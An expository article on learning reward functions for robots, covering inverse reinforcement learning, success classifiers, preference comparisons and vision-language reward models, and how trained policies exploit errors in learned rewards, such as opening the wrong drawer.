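A reward for walking can be written in one line, but there is no obvious formula for setting a plate gently in a rack. A person who can't write the formula may still be able to do the task, recognise a good result or say which of two attempts was better. A program can fit a *learned reward*, also called a reward model, to the demonstrations, success examples or comparisons that the person provides.

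### Why a demonstration doesn't settle the reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward function under which recorded behaviour would be best, but many reward functions fit that behaviour equally well.

Suppose a room is either cold or warm, and each hour the controller can leave it as it is or change it, at no cost. An expert always makes the room warm and keeps it warm. Here are four rewards that explain this, and what each would recommend in a second building where every warm hour costs 5:

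| Reward per cold hour | Reward per warm hour | Best when heating is free | Best when a warm hour costs 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | Warm | Cold |
| 0 | 100 | Warm | Warm |
| −20 | −19 | Warm | Cold |
| 0 | 0 | Either | Cold |

The last reward explains the expert's behaviour only trivially, because it makes all behaviour equally good. The other three are reasonable, but they lead to different behaviour once heating costs money. The expert never had to give anything up for warmth, so the recordings don't show how much warmth is worth. Recordings from a building with expensive heat would reveal something about it. If the expert still heats at a price of 5, a warm hour must be worth at least 5 more than a cold one.

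### A helicopter and its pilot

Early algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning started with a guess at the weights of the reward terms, then repeatedly computed the best policy for those weights, compared its behaviour with the expert's and adjusted the weights. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) tried this in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, using a 1.4-metre model helicopter that had to perform flips, rolls and steep sideways circles. The reward had 24 terms, including squared errors in position and speed, squared control inputs and squared changes in those inputs from one step to the next.

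The intermediate weights that the algorithm proposed were often unsafe to fly, so the team applied the same principle by hand, changing the weights of the terms on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot. For the flip, they spent about an hour finding weights that worked in simulation, but the real helicopter oscillated. The pilot's flips had no oscillation, so the team raised the penalty on changes in the inputs, which gave them the final controller.

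The team did use a simulator, but they built it from flight data. Five minutes of flying were enough for the flips and rolls.

Four years later, *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) used demonstrations to find the target path instead of the weights. The pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the team kept roughly the best five. The program lined these flights up in time and inferred the path that the pilot had been trying to follow, subject to the helicopter's physics. Averaging the flights would not have worked, because the pilot flew parts of the manoeuvre faster on some attempts than on others, and the average could be a path that no helicopter can fly.

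The reward then only had to penalise deviations from that path, and the team found that many different reward functions worked well. They think this is because the inferred path, unlike many of their hand-written paths, was very close to one the helicopter could fly. In the tic-toc, the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. Hand-written paths for it failed repeatedly, while the inferred path worked on the first flight. The pilot agreed that the controller flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

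On this machine, then, the target was harder to write by hand than the weights. When a task amounts to following a path, the designer can record the path and write the rest of the reward by hand. This doesn't help much when the right path changes every time, such as when a robot has to pour into a cup that could be anywhere on the table.

### Treating the expert as slightly random

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard answer to the ambiguity. Their model assumes that the expert usually chooses good trajectories but sometimes chooses worse ones, with a probability that falls exponentially as the return $R(\tau)$ of the trajectory $\tau$ gets lower:

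$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(R(\tau))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(R(\tau')).$$

The sum $Z$ runs over every trajectory the expert could have produced. The program looks for the reward that makes the recorded trajectories most probable.

Suppose the expert decides once a day whether to heat the room, and the program gives a cold day a reward of 0 and a warm day a reward of $r$. The probability of heating is then $e^r/(e^r + 1)$. The best fit is $r = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$ if the expert heats on 9 days out of 10, and $r = \ln 99 \approx 4.6$ if the expert heats on 99 days out of 100. The size of the reward therefore depends on how often the expert leaves the room cold. This is sensible if the cold days were mistakes, but if the expert was on holiday, $r$ is a poor measure of how much they value a warm room. If the expert heats every day, the fit pushes $r$ towards infinity, so practical programs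 also penalise extreme values.

When the reward is a weighted sum of terms, many patterns of behaviour match the expert's average total for each term. The formula gives the one with maximum entropy, hence the name. This is the most random of them, so it requires the fewest assumptions beyond the data. The formula doesn't recover the expert's true reward, because the heating records don't contain enough information to identify it.

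To fit the weights, the program compares averages:

$$\text{change in a term's weight} \;\propto\; \text{expert's average total} - \text{current policy's average total}.$$

If the expert steers less abruptly than the policy does, the weight on abrupt steering goes down, which increases the penalty. The helicopter team made essentially the same adjustment by hand.

### The policy inside the loop

That update needs averages from a policy that is good for the current weights, so the standard algorithm solves for a new policy every time the weights change. Solving is quick when the equations are known and there are few states. On a robot with unknown physics, each solve means training a policy on the machine, so 50 updates at two hours each would take 100 hours. Computing $Z$ directly is no easier, because it requires a sum over all possible trajectories. Ten on/off decisions already give 1,024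 of them, and a robot arm has infinitely many.

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, turned the nesting inside out, so that the program updates the reward during a single run of policy training:

1. The robot makes a few attempts with its current policy.
2. The program adjusts the reward so that the demonstrations score better relative to all the attempts so far.
3. It improves the policy a little on the new reward, and the robot tries again.

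The attempts serve two purposes, because they train the policy and also stand in for the trajectories in $Z$:

$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\exp(R(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)},$$

where $q(\tau_j)$ is the probability density with which the robot's policies produce attempt $\tau_j$. Dividing by it corrects for the fact that the robot makes some attempts far more often than others. As the policy improves, it produces more of the high-scoring attempts that contribute most to $Z$, so the estimate improves too.

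Finn and colleagues tested this by having a PR2, a two-armed research robot, learn to place a plate in a rack and pour almonds into a cup. People demonstrated each task 25 to 30 times by moving the robot's arm by hand. The robot then needed 90 attempts to learn the plate task. It learned the pouring task for two cup positions, which took 75 and 130 attempts.

| Task | Earlier sampling method | Policy trained together with the reward | New policy trained on the finished reward |
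| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring | 10% | 85% | 34% |

The last column matters most to someone who wants to reuse the reward function. The plate reward worked for new positions, but the pouring reward mostly didn't. Finn and colleagues attribute this failure to demonstrations that covered only a small part of the possible variation, and note that a user can keep the policy and discard the reward. But the robot then has to repeat the whole procedure for a new cup position.

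They had also tried to write a reward for the plate task by hand. With it, the robot moved fast but too aggressively and cracked a plate during training. The hand-written reward did fail on hardware, but they don't say how long they spent on it, and a stronger penalty on speed near the rack might have fixed the problem. The pouring task is a better argument for learning the reward, because the robot never succeeded when the program had to fit a quadratic cost, the form that control engineers usually write.

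A person still had to make several choices. For the plate, the designers made the reward depend on the gripper's position and speed relative to the target. They also built in a preference for rewards that change smoothly and rise steadily through each demonstration. An attempt to learn the reward directly from camera pixels failed because too many rewards fitted the data.

### Five demonstrations and a program

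*Beyond Pixels* gets by with five demonstrations because it searches among short computer programs, which can't fit the recordings in as many accidental ways as a large neural network can. The search uses no robot time:

1. Vision software tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target in three dimensions, and describes their positions relative to one another.
2. A language model splits the task into stages and writes several programs that turn these positions into a progress score.
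3. Bayesian optimisation adjusts the numbers in each program, such as distance thresholds, so that the score rises through the demonstrations and changes stage at the right moments.
4. The language model looks at the best programs and their scores, then writes new versions.

This takes one to eight hours of computing, plus about a minute in which someone points out the relevant objects. The finished score serves as a potential function for shaping. On a real robot arm, policies trained with it succeeded as follows, out of 20 attempts each:

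| Task | Training time | Success signal only | Reward network pretrained on many robots | Learned program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening a box | 20 minutes | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Inserting a peg | 20 minutes | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Unscrewing a bulb | 60 minutes | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The same box-opening program also worked when the experimenters moved the box, turned the camera by nearly 45 degrees or substituted a different box. After 30 minutes of training in each condition, the policies succeeded in 15 to 20 of 20 attempts. The pretrained network's policies succeeded in 10 of 20 after the smallest change and at most 2 of 20 after any other. The policies also started from demonstrations, 5 for each policy or 20 for the bulb.

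A test in simulation shows why it helps to use a program. When the experimenters replaced it with a neural network fitted to the same tracked points, the network's score followed the progress of successful attempts almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. But it ranked successful, partly successful and random attempts less accurately, and the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.60. All five demonstrations were successes, and a score that only counts seconds also rises perfectly through every success, so checking a learned reward only on successful recordings can't show whether it measures progress or just elapsed time.

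The demonstrations have to be varied. In one simulated task, five demonstrations covering an eighth of the possible positions gave a reward that ranked attempts well at familiar positions but hardly at all at new ones, where the correlation was 0.17 instead of 0.92. The quality of the demonstrations mattered less. Three poor demonstrations out of five did no harm, but five poor ones ruined the reward at new positions.

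The method also assumes that good attempts always move forward. If a peg jams, the robot has to pull it back and try again, but the learned score penalises the withdrawal. The score can also be wrong when something blocks the camera's view of the object.

The robot earns a bonus for each milestone and keeps it even if it later drops the object. The proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged assumes the task never ends, so when attempts do end, the designer has to set the final potential to zero, as with any other shaping.

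### Photographs of the finished task

Photographing a book on a shelf is much easier than guiding a robot arm through the motion of putting it there. Engineers can use such photographs to train a *success classifier*, a neural network that estimates the probability $p$ that a camera image shows success. The reward is usually $\log p$, which also provides some shaping because it tends to rise gradually as the scene gets closer to success.

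A learner can easily exploit a classifier that stays fixed during training. Suppose the classifier's training images show a mug on a coaster and a mug elsewhere on the table. None of them shows the robot's arm hiding the mug, so the classifier's output for such an image could be anything. If the output is high, the learner will find it and keep the arm there, because it searches for high outputs. Adding negative examples helps only if someone thinks to include images like this one.

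The remedy is to keep retraining the classifier, with the success photographs as positives and the robot's own recent images as negatives. With equal numbers of each, the best possible output for a given kind of image is

$$D = \frac{\text{share among success photographs}}{\text{share among success photographs} + \text{share among the robot's images}}.$$

If the robot hides the mug in 60% of its images and no success photograph shows a hidden mug, the output for that scene is $0/(0 + 0.6) = 0$, so the robot no longer gets reward for hiding it. The negatives also include the robot's real successes, but even when 90% of its images show the mug on the coaster, the output for that scene is $1/(1 + 0.9) \approx 0.53$, still well above the output for anything else.

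This works less well when a real success doesn't look like any of the photographs, because the classifier is then trained on it only as a negative. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) deals with this by having a person check, at regular intervals, whether the recent image with the highest classifier output shows a success. If it does, the image joins the positives. Checking the highest outputs makes sense because a learner can exploit the classifier only where its output is too high.

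They gave a real robot arm 80 success images for each of three tasks. The success rates below come from ten trials each:

| Task | Robot time | Questions | Fixed classifier | Robot's images as negatives | Questions only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mug onto coaster | 1.5 hours | 25 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Cloth over box | 4 hours | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book onto shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

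The fixed classifier failed every time, and neither remedy worked reliably on its own. Answering 75 questions at five seconds each takes about six minutes, but someone has to be available for the whole three hours.

For the cloth task, Singh and colleagues also tried a hand-written reward based on the gripper's distance from its final position. The gripper moved there in a straight line, and the cloth didn't drape over the box. This was a weak baseline because the reward didn't measure the cloth at all. A hand-built detector, like the one that outlines a cloth and checks its overlap with a frame, would be a fairer comparison. In the book task, the learned reward has an advantage that is harder to match by hand. The shelf had several empty slots, and the photographs included more than one of them, so the robot learned to use whichever was nearest.

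The main limitation is that a photograph of the result doesn't show how the robot got there. A plate in a rack looks the same in a photograph whether the robot placed it gently or slammed it in.

### Choosing the better of two

A person who watches two attempts can judge gentleness. To learn from such choices, programs usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring attempt A to attempt B depends on their returns $G$:

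$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{\exp(G_A)}{\exp(G_A) + \exp(G_B)}.$$

If the current reward gives A a return of 3 and B a return of 1, the model predicts that the person will choose A 88% of the time. With equal returns it predicts 50%. The program adjusts the reward to reduce the *cross-entropy loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.13 if the person chooses A and 2.13 if they choose B. If they choose B, the adjustment moves the two returns closer together or reverses their order.

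This is the maximum-entropy formula with two alternatives instead of every possible trajectory, which is very useful without a simulator. A demonstration is informative only in relation to everything else the expert could have done, and that depends on the physics. A comparison includes both alternatives, so the program can fit the reward from recordings alone.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this could work with neural networks. While the policy trained, people compared clips one or two seconds long, and the program kept updating the reward from their answers. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match policies trained on the true reward. At three to five seconds each, those comparisons take less than an hour. With 900 comparisons, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips,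 a task for which the experimenters had no reward function.

In one experiment, a program used the true reward to choose the better clip in each comparison. With 1,400 of these comparisons, robots trained on the learned reward performed slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this was because the learned reward assigned value to behaviour that usually comes before a reward, much as a shaping reward does. Similarly, for a simulated four-legged robot, asking people to prefer clips in which the robot was upright helped more than the hand-written bonus for staying upright.

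The comparisons have to continue during training. When the program collected them only at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal from the early clips. One policy for the video game Pong then learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it played endless rallies. A person also can't judge what a clip doesn't show. The original robot tasks penalised motor effort, and Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because viewers can't see effort. On real equipment, a designer can add the penalty back by hand, since a power meter measures effort better than any viewer could.

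### When a person is the only instrument

No sensor measures whether a powered leg brace feels comfortable, so a designer has to ask the wearer. The number of questions becomes a problem. If the wearer walks for one minute with each of two settings before answering, 700 comparisons take more than 23 hours of walking.

Searching a few settings takes far fewer trials than fitting a neural network. The three people who tuned a real drone's backflips by eye needed only 15 trials each, because the search covered two settings. A designer working on a brace could likewise let the wearer choose among a few values for the timing and strength of its push, and leave the rest of the controller unchanged.

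### A loss that gives up on some answers

People make mistakes, and they sometimes choose for reasons that no reward term captures. Cross-entropy gives such answers a lot of influence. Muslimani and colleagues, whose alignment coefficient counts how often a reward ranks pairs as a person does, turned a smooth version of that score into a loss called Soft-TAC:

$$L = 1 - \text{average of } \; y \tanh\!\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big).$$

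Here $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if they preferred the second, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the loss changes with the difference in return. Because $\tanh$ levels off at 1 and −1, when the learned reward gives the rejected trajectory a much higher return, narrowing the gap slightly hardly changes the loss.

Suppose the program is learning a single weight on a car's progress. The preferred car made 1 unit more progress than the other in eight of ten comparisons, and 3 units less in the remaining two. Under cross-entropy, the two exceptions push the weight down almost as strongly as the other eight comparisons push it up, and the weight settles at 0.16. Under Soft-TAC with $\alpha = 1$, the effect of the exceptions fades as the weight grows, so the weight keeps rising until training stops.

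Muslimani and colleagues prove that in the limit of very large $\alpha$, wrong answers don't change which reward is best, as long as each pair is more likely to get the right answer than the wrong one. This helps if the exceptions are mistakes. But if they are the two occasions when a slower car avoided a crash, they are the most important answers in the set, and they will have little effect on the reward Soft-TAC learns unless that reward has a term for the danger.

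The tests, all in simulation, gave these averages:

| Task and measure | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC | Existing hand-written reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| One-legged hopper, return | 991 | 1,011 | 2,540 |
| Reaching arm, return | −30.6 | −23.3 | −3.5 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time in seconds | 277.7 | 270.7 | 276.0 |

Only the difference in lap times between the two losses is statistically clear. The hand-written rewards did far better than the learned ones in the first three tasks, though for the hopper and the arm this is partly because the score is the hand-written reward. Still, the learned rewards fell well short even when the researchers derived thousands of comparisons from each person's numerical ratings. In Lunar Lander, a fairer test, a reward learned from 148 comparisons by one expert did about as well as rewards whose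 weights practitioners tuned with the alignment score, and much better than those tuned without it.

The racing result supports learning only weakly, because the program learned just one weight, the weight on progress, from 1,429 pairs ranked by lap time. Soft-TAC set it to 7.0 and cross-entropy set it to 0.5, compared with 1.0 in the existing reward. An engineer might have found a higher value by trying a few. The driving styles make a better case, because it is easier to recognise timid driving than to say how large a collision penalty would produce it. Soft-TAC used 118 comparisons to learn separate rewards for aggressive and timid driving, and the resulting policies behaved very differently.

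### What the designer gives up by not writing the reward

The four ways of getting a reward need different kinds of work, and they leave the designer with different things to correct:

| Source of the reward | Work for people | Can someone read it? | In new situations | To correct it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by hand | Choosing terms and tuning weights | Yes | Applies wherever its sensors still measure the right thing | Edit a term |
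| Demonstrations | 5 to 30 skilled performances in the robot-arm studies | Only if it is a formula or program | Depends on how varied the demonstrations were | Record more, or edit the program |
| Success examples | About 80 photographs and some yes/no answers | No | Unreliable for scenes unlike the photographs | Add labelled images and retrain |
| Comparisons | Roughly a hundred to several thousand choices | Only if it is a weighted sum of known terms | Unreliable for behaviour unlike the clips | Add comparisons and retrain |

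A hand-written reward has its clearest advantage over a learned one when an engineer needs to correct a working machine. If a heating plant starts its units too often, the engineer can raise the weight on the penalty for starts and predict the direction of the effect. With a success classifier, the engineer has to find images that represent the problem, but an image can't show how often a unit starts. Retraining the classifier may also change the reward where it was fine.

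How readable a reward is depends more on its form than on where its numbers came from. The racing weights came from comparisons, but anyone can see that one of them is 7.0 and question it. The box-opening program came from demonstrations, and an engineer could fix its handling of a jammed peg by adding a stage that allows moving back. A network that maps pixels to a number allows neither kind of check or repair, so engineers can only test how it scores recorded and staged attempts, including failures.

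A designer can also learn only the part of the reward that is hard to write by hand. For the plate, a classifier could detect whether it is in the right slot, while a hand-written penalty on the gripper's speed near the rack discourages rough placement. The penalty needs only the robot's joint sensors, and if a plate still cracks, the designer has one number to change.

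## Using pretrained vision-language models as reward functions

A vision-language model, which has learned from images and text together, might handle a new task without the new photographs that a single-task success classifier would need. Researchers want one model that takes a video and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and returns a reward, so that nobody has to design a reward for each task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin et al., 2026) counts 114 methods that work towards this.

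### What the number can mean

These methods return different quantities under the name "reward". Suppose a robot carries a cup most of the way to the shelf and then drops it into the sink:

| Output | Question it answers | When the cup falls | Suited to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | Is the task done? | Stays at "no" | Accepting or rejecting finished attempts |
| Progress | How much of the task is done? | Drops, say from 80% to 10% | Rewarding individual steps |
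| Comparison | Which of two moments or attempts is better? | Prefers the earlier moment | Choosing among attempts |
| Expected future return | How well will this policy do from here? | Depends on whether the robot can get the cup out | Deciding when a person should step in |

A score of 0.7 could mean either that there is a 70% chance the task is done or that 70% of the work is done. An expected return is also specific to one policy. If a new policy is better at getting cups out of sinks, the old values are too low for it.

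Comparisons are often easier to get right than absolute scores, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. But a designer who wants to know overall progress has to add up many small comparisons, along with their errors. If each of 50 comparisons overestimates progress by one percentage point, the total is 50 percentage points too high.

### Grading whole attempts

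Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a model to watch an attempt and grade its final state from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). They could draw on a public collection of about a million recordings from 22 types of robot, but these were demonstrations, so they showed successes. A model trained only on successes could learn to answer 5 every time. The team therefore made failures out of them:

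1. Give each successful recording a grade of 5.
2. Keep the video and change the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot deserves a 1 if the instruction was to clean the pot, and a middling grade if it was to put the pepper on a shelf.
3. Keep the instruction and cut the video short, so that the robot seems to stop partway.
4. Have another vision-language model check every new example against a written description of the grades, and discard those that don't fit.
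5. Add recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people score robot policies on real tasks. These include natural failures.
6. Fine-tune an existing vision-language model, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, on the resulting 45,072 examples.

On test videos that people had checked, the larger model's grades were off by 0.67 on average, the smallest error among 22 models. Training without the artificial failures raised the smaller model's overall error from 0.85 to 1.45, but barely changed its error on the RoboArena recordings, which was 0.81 with them and 0.80 without. The rest of the test set contains failures made by the same method as the training examples, so much of the improvement may come from learning to recognise failures made that way.

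The team then used the larger model to train a real robot arm on two tasks that were new to the model. The arm started with a policy learned from demonstrations and received one reward at the end of each attempt. These are the success rates over 20 test trials:

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Opening a drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model for robotics | 10% | 45% |
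| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The improvement over the starting policy is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between RoboReward and the person on the monkey task (10 successes versus 15) could be due to chance.

Training took 6,000 steps, with at most 70 per attempt, so the person had to judge at least 86 attempts. That is little extra work for someone who is already there to put the monkey back. A reward model saves much more work when robots practise unattended or have to learn many tasks.

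### Rewarding a drop in the steps that remain

Ghasemipour and colleagues built the reward from the same kind of model as the policy:

1. Collect demonstrations, each with the goal that it reached.
2. Fine-tune a vision-language model to do two things from the camera images and the goal: copy the demonstrator's next action, and predict how many steps remain until the goal.
3. Freeze one copy of the model to compute rewards, and let another copy practise as the policy.
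4. End an attempt when the predicted number of remaining steps falls almost to zero, and count it as a success.

If $d(o_t)$ is the predicted number of steps remaining at image $o_t$, the reward is

$$r_t = d(o_t) - d(o_{t+1}).$$

When a robot inserting a peg reduces the predicted number of steps remaining from 40 to 37, it receives a reward of 3. If it then drops the peg and the prediction rises to 60, it receives a reward of -23.

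This is close to a shaping reward with the potential $\Phi = -d$, except that the discount factor is missing. Ghasemipour and colleagues show what the difference does by splitting the reward in two:

$$r_t = \underbrace{\gamma\,\Phi(o_{t+1}) - \Phi(o_t)}_{\text{shaping}} \;-\; \underbrace{(1-\gamma)\,d(o_{t+1})}_{\text{running charge}}$$

They used a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$. When the predicted number of remaining steps falls from 40 to 37, the reward of 3 is a shaping term of 6.7 minus a penalty of 3.7. The penalty at each step is a tenth of the predicted remaining steps. By the shaping theorem, the shaping term doesn't affect which policy is best in an endless task, so the policy in effect learns to keep the penalty low.

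The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't cover errors in the predictions. Suppose the model wrongly predicts 5 remaining steps whenever the peg rests beside the socket. The penalty for waiting there is only 0.5 per step, while the penalty for backing off to try again, at a correctly predicted 40 steps, is 4, so the robot may learn to wait.

The penalty is also why a policy can become faster than its demonstrators, since it is penalized less if it quickly reaches states from which they would soon have finished. In a toy example, the demonstrators visited five other points before heading for the goal, but the trained policy went almost straight to the goal.

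On real robots that push blocks around a table, practice raised the success rate from about 62% to about 87%. Each experiment ran for about 20 hours on three or four robots. One person watched them all and stepped in when a block fell off the table or a robot had left its blocks in place for too long. The practice added only about 3% to the number of recorded attempts. Imitation alone did about as well with 20% of the demonstrations as with 80%, so collecting more would have helped little. The robots also learned to push a plastic banana, which was not in their training data, and their success rate rose from 63% to 85% in eight hours on two robots.

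The method still needs many demonstrations on the same kind of robot, and the camera images have to show whether the task succeeded. In a simulated insertion task, no camera showed whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so the team added a bonus for actual success. On a real robot, giving that bonus would require a sensor to detect when the peg was fully inserted.

### Progress labels taken from the clock

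In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three separate models from the same base model. One compares two images, one estimates progress and one judges whether the task is complete. Nobody had to grade the progress images, because each was labeled by its time in the demonstration. An image 70% of the way through was labeled as 70% progress.

On new recordings, the progress model's estimates differed from these labels by 0.30 on average, compared with 0.38 for the base model. Neither model is accurate. Always answering 0.5 would give an average error of 0.27 if the test images, like the training images, are spread evenly over the eleven labels from 0 to 1.

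The scores still improved imitation learning on real robots. The team used them to weight each piece of recorded behaviour, and this beat ordinary fine-tuning on all four real tasks. They used the models as rewards for reinforcement learning only in simulation, where all three improved the starting policy on average and the progress model helped most. The real robots were never trained by trial and error to raise the scores, so they had no opportunity to exploit errors in them.

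### Rewriting the instruction

A designer can also improve the instruction instead of adapting the model. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) found in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* that an unadapted vision-language model often labels an attempt successful too early, for example when a robot has only picked up the object it should move. In a simulated task with a can, the model accepted 26% of the clips that didn't show success. If a robot succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and the model accepts all of the successes and 26% of the failures, 83% of the rewarded attempts are failures.

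Their method, Demo2Reward, searches for a better instruction before training starts:

1. Cut a few demonstrations into clips that end at different moments, and have a person label whether the task is done at the end of each.
2. Show a second model the current instruction and some clips that the reward model judged wrongly, and ask it for a new instruction.
3. Keep the new instruction if it scores better on the clips. The share of failures correctly rejected counts 100 times as much as the share of successes correctly accepted.
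4. Repeat this 100 times, and run ten such searches in case some get stuck on an instruction that rejects everything.

For the can, this reduced false acceptances to zero, but the model then missed 31% of the successes. This is usually a good tradeoff because missed successes mostly slow learning, while rewarded failures can teach the wrong behavior. The true error rates may be higher because the clips used to measure them also guided the search, and every failure clip was the early part of a successful demonstration.

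The finished instructions are human-readable but don't always describe the task. One instruction for closing a box with its lid required the closed box to be off the table. Another called a blue stick red, and the model apparently also identified the stick as red.

In the real-robot test, Gumbsch and colleagues compared three rewards for training an arm to put a lid it was holding on a pot, with three training runs for each. Demo2Reward did as well as a hand-defined success criterion. The unadapted model often gave false rewards, and after about 100 attempts, Demo2Reward's success rate was 20% higher than the unadapted model's.

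The hand-written reward only checked whether the gripper was within 2.5 cm horizontally and 3.5 cm vertically of a fixed position. The robot's joint sensors provide the gripper's position and the rule fits on one line, so the hand-written reward was also simpler. The result is encouraging mainly for tasks such as folding cloth, where success can't be judged from the gripper's position.

Gumbsch and colleagues also tried RoboReward on four simulated tasks, but policies trained with it rarely succeeded. Simulated images look different from the real videos in RoboReward's training data, but a new camera or workshop could also cause problems. A designer should test any such model on images from the robot before training with it.

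### What 27 evaluators notice

In November 2026, Liang and colleagues published the broadest test so far, with 27 evaluators and 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Annotators marked, frame by frame, when a robot met a condition of the task and when it no longer did. In one recording, a robot puts books back on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over, so the correct progress score falls to zero.

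The best evaluators were good at judging finished attempts. For three of them, the attempt with the highest final score was the most complete one in at least three quarters of cases, whereas a random choice would be the most complete in fewer than half. Full successes were about twice as common in the top tenth of attempts, as ranked by a good evaluator, as in a random sample.

They were much worse at noticing lost progress. The F1 score in this table combines the share of real losses that an evaluator notices with the share of its reported losses that are real, and a perfect score is 1:

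| Evaluator | Agreement with elapsed time | Losses noticed | Reported losses that are real | F1 for losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A clock that ignores the video | 1.00 | 0% | none reported | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.93 | 24% | 70% | 0.35 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.92 | 47% | 17% | 0.25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 24% | 74% | 0.37 |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 26% | 18% | 0.21 |
| RoboReward (smaller version) | 0.81 | 4% | 21% | 0.07 |

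GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model, had the highest F1 of all 27 evaluators but missed three quarters of the losses. Flora-Rewarder, a model specialised for robots, detected more of them, but most of the losses it reported hadn't happened. When the shelf fell over, five of the nine evaluators that Liang and colleagues plotted lowered their scores, and two ended with higher scores than before.

The elapsed-time column shows how closely a model's scores rise with time in successful attempts. Researchers often use this metric to judge progress models, although a model that only output the elapsed time would get a perfect result.

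Misplaced objects were especially hard to detect. Unlike a dropped cup, which looks like a setback, a cup on the wrong shelf looks like progress unless the model checks the instruction. The specialised evaluators detected at most half of these errors.

None of the 27 evaluators could report that the camera didn't show the outcome, although more than a third of the single-camera views gave incomplete evidence. When a view showed nothing relevant to the task, most evaluators that compared two images still reported progress. Extra cameras helped models that have a separate input for each camera. A designer can also have the arm move out of the way before the final picture.

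### Why training asks more than filtering

A filter scores attempts a policy has already made, but training changes the policy to get higher scores, which can make a rare scoring error common.

In the drawer task from *CriticHack*, a robot has to open the middle of several drawers, and Robometer supplies the reward. Successes and wrong-drawer failures rose together in this task. Robometer is accurate by the usual test, since it scores a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But it scores a success above an attempt that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure is higher because most failures achieve very little and score low.

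A simple model of training predicts what happens next. If training raises the average reward while keeping the policy close to its starting behaviour, the share of each outcome changes as follows:

$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p_{\text{old}}\; e^{\,r/\beta}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the outcome, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy change more. The table treats every attempt with the same outcome as if it earned that outcome's average reward. It uses $\beta = 0.5$, which roughly matches the measured drop in other failures:

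| Outcome | Share before training | Average reward | Predicted share after | Measured share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

Successful attempts and attempts on the wrong drawer both become more common because both score far above the average attempt. RoboReward had the same problem, with successes rising by 6 percentage points and attempts on the wrong drawer by 12.

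The same scores would be useful for filtering attempts. If a threshold kept every attempt that opened one of the two drawers and nothing else, 55% of the kept attempts would be successes, compared with 17% of all attempts. A person who wanted 20 good recordings would have to watch about 36 attempts instead of 116, and could discard the ones that opened the wrong drawer.

The problem also appeared when the policies trained in simulation were run on a real arm. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 8% of attempts with the starting policy, 24% after training with Robometer, and 10% after training with the simulator's true measure of success.

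These results qualify a finding by Lee and colleagues. In their simulations, more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. But they measured the policies' success rate, which also rose in the drawer task.

*CriticHack* proposes a check that a designer can do before training and without a simulator:

1. Run the starting policy, 120 to 512 times in the published studies.
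2. Watch the videos and label each attempt as a success, an action on the wrong object or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if attempts on the wrong object score higher, on average, than the attempts they could replace. For the drawers, those are all attempts.

The check gave the right answer in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. In one study, a robot had to stack a particular cube, and stacks with the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%, as predicted. At 45 seconds per attempt, 120 attempts take an hour and a half.

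Repairing a reward that fails the check is harder. The published repair uses a simulator to put the other objects back where they started, then re-renders the images and scores them. Cancelling the reward whenever another object moved didn't work, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. Training more gently only slowed the problem down. Without a simulator, the designer could put a sensor on the target drawer, or use the model only to select attempts for a person to check.

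### The shortage of recorded failures

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* that reward models give scores that are too high because they are trained on too few real failures. Failures are expensive to collect on hardware, and researchers who train robots by imitation usually discard the ones they have.

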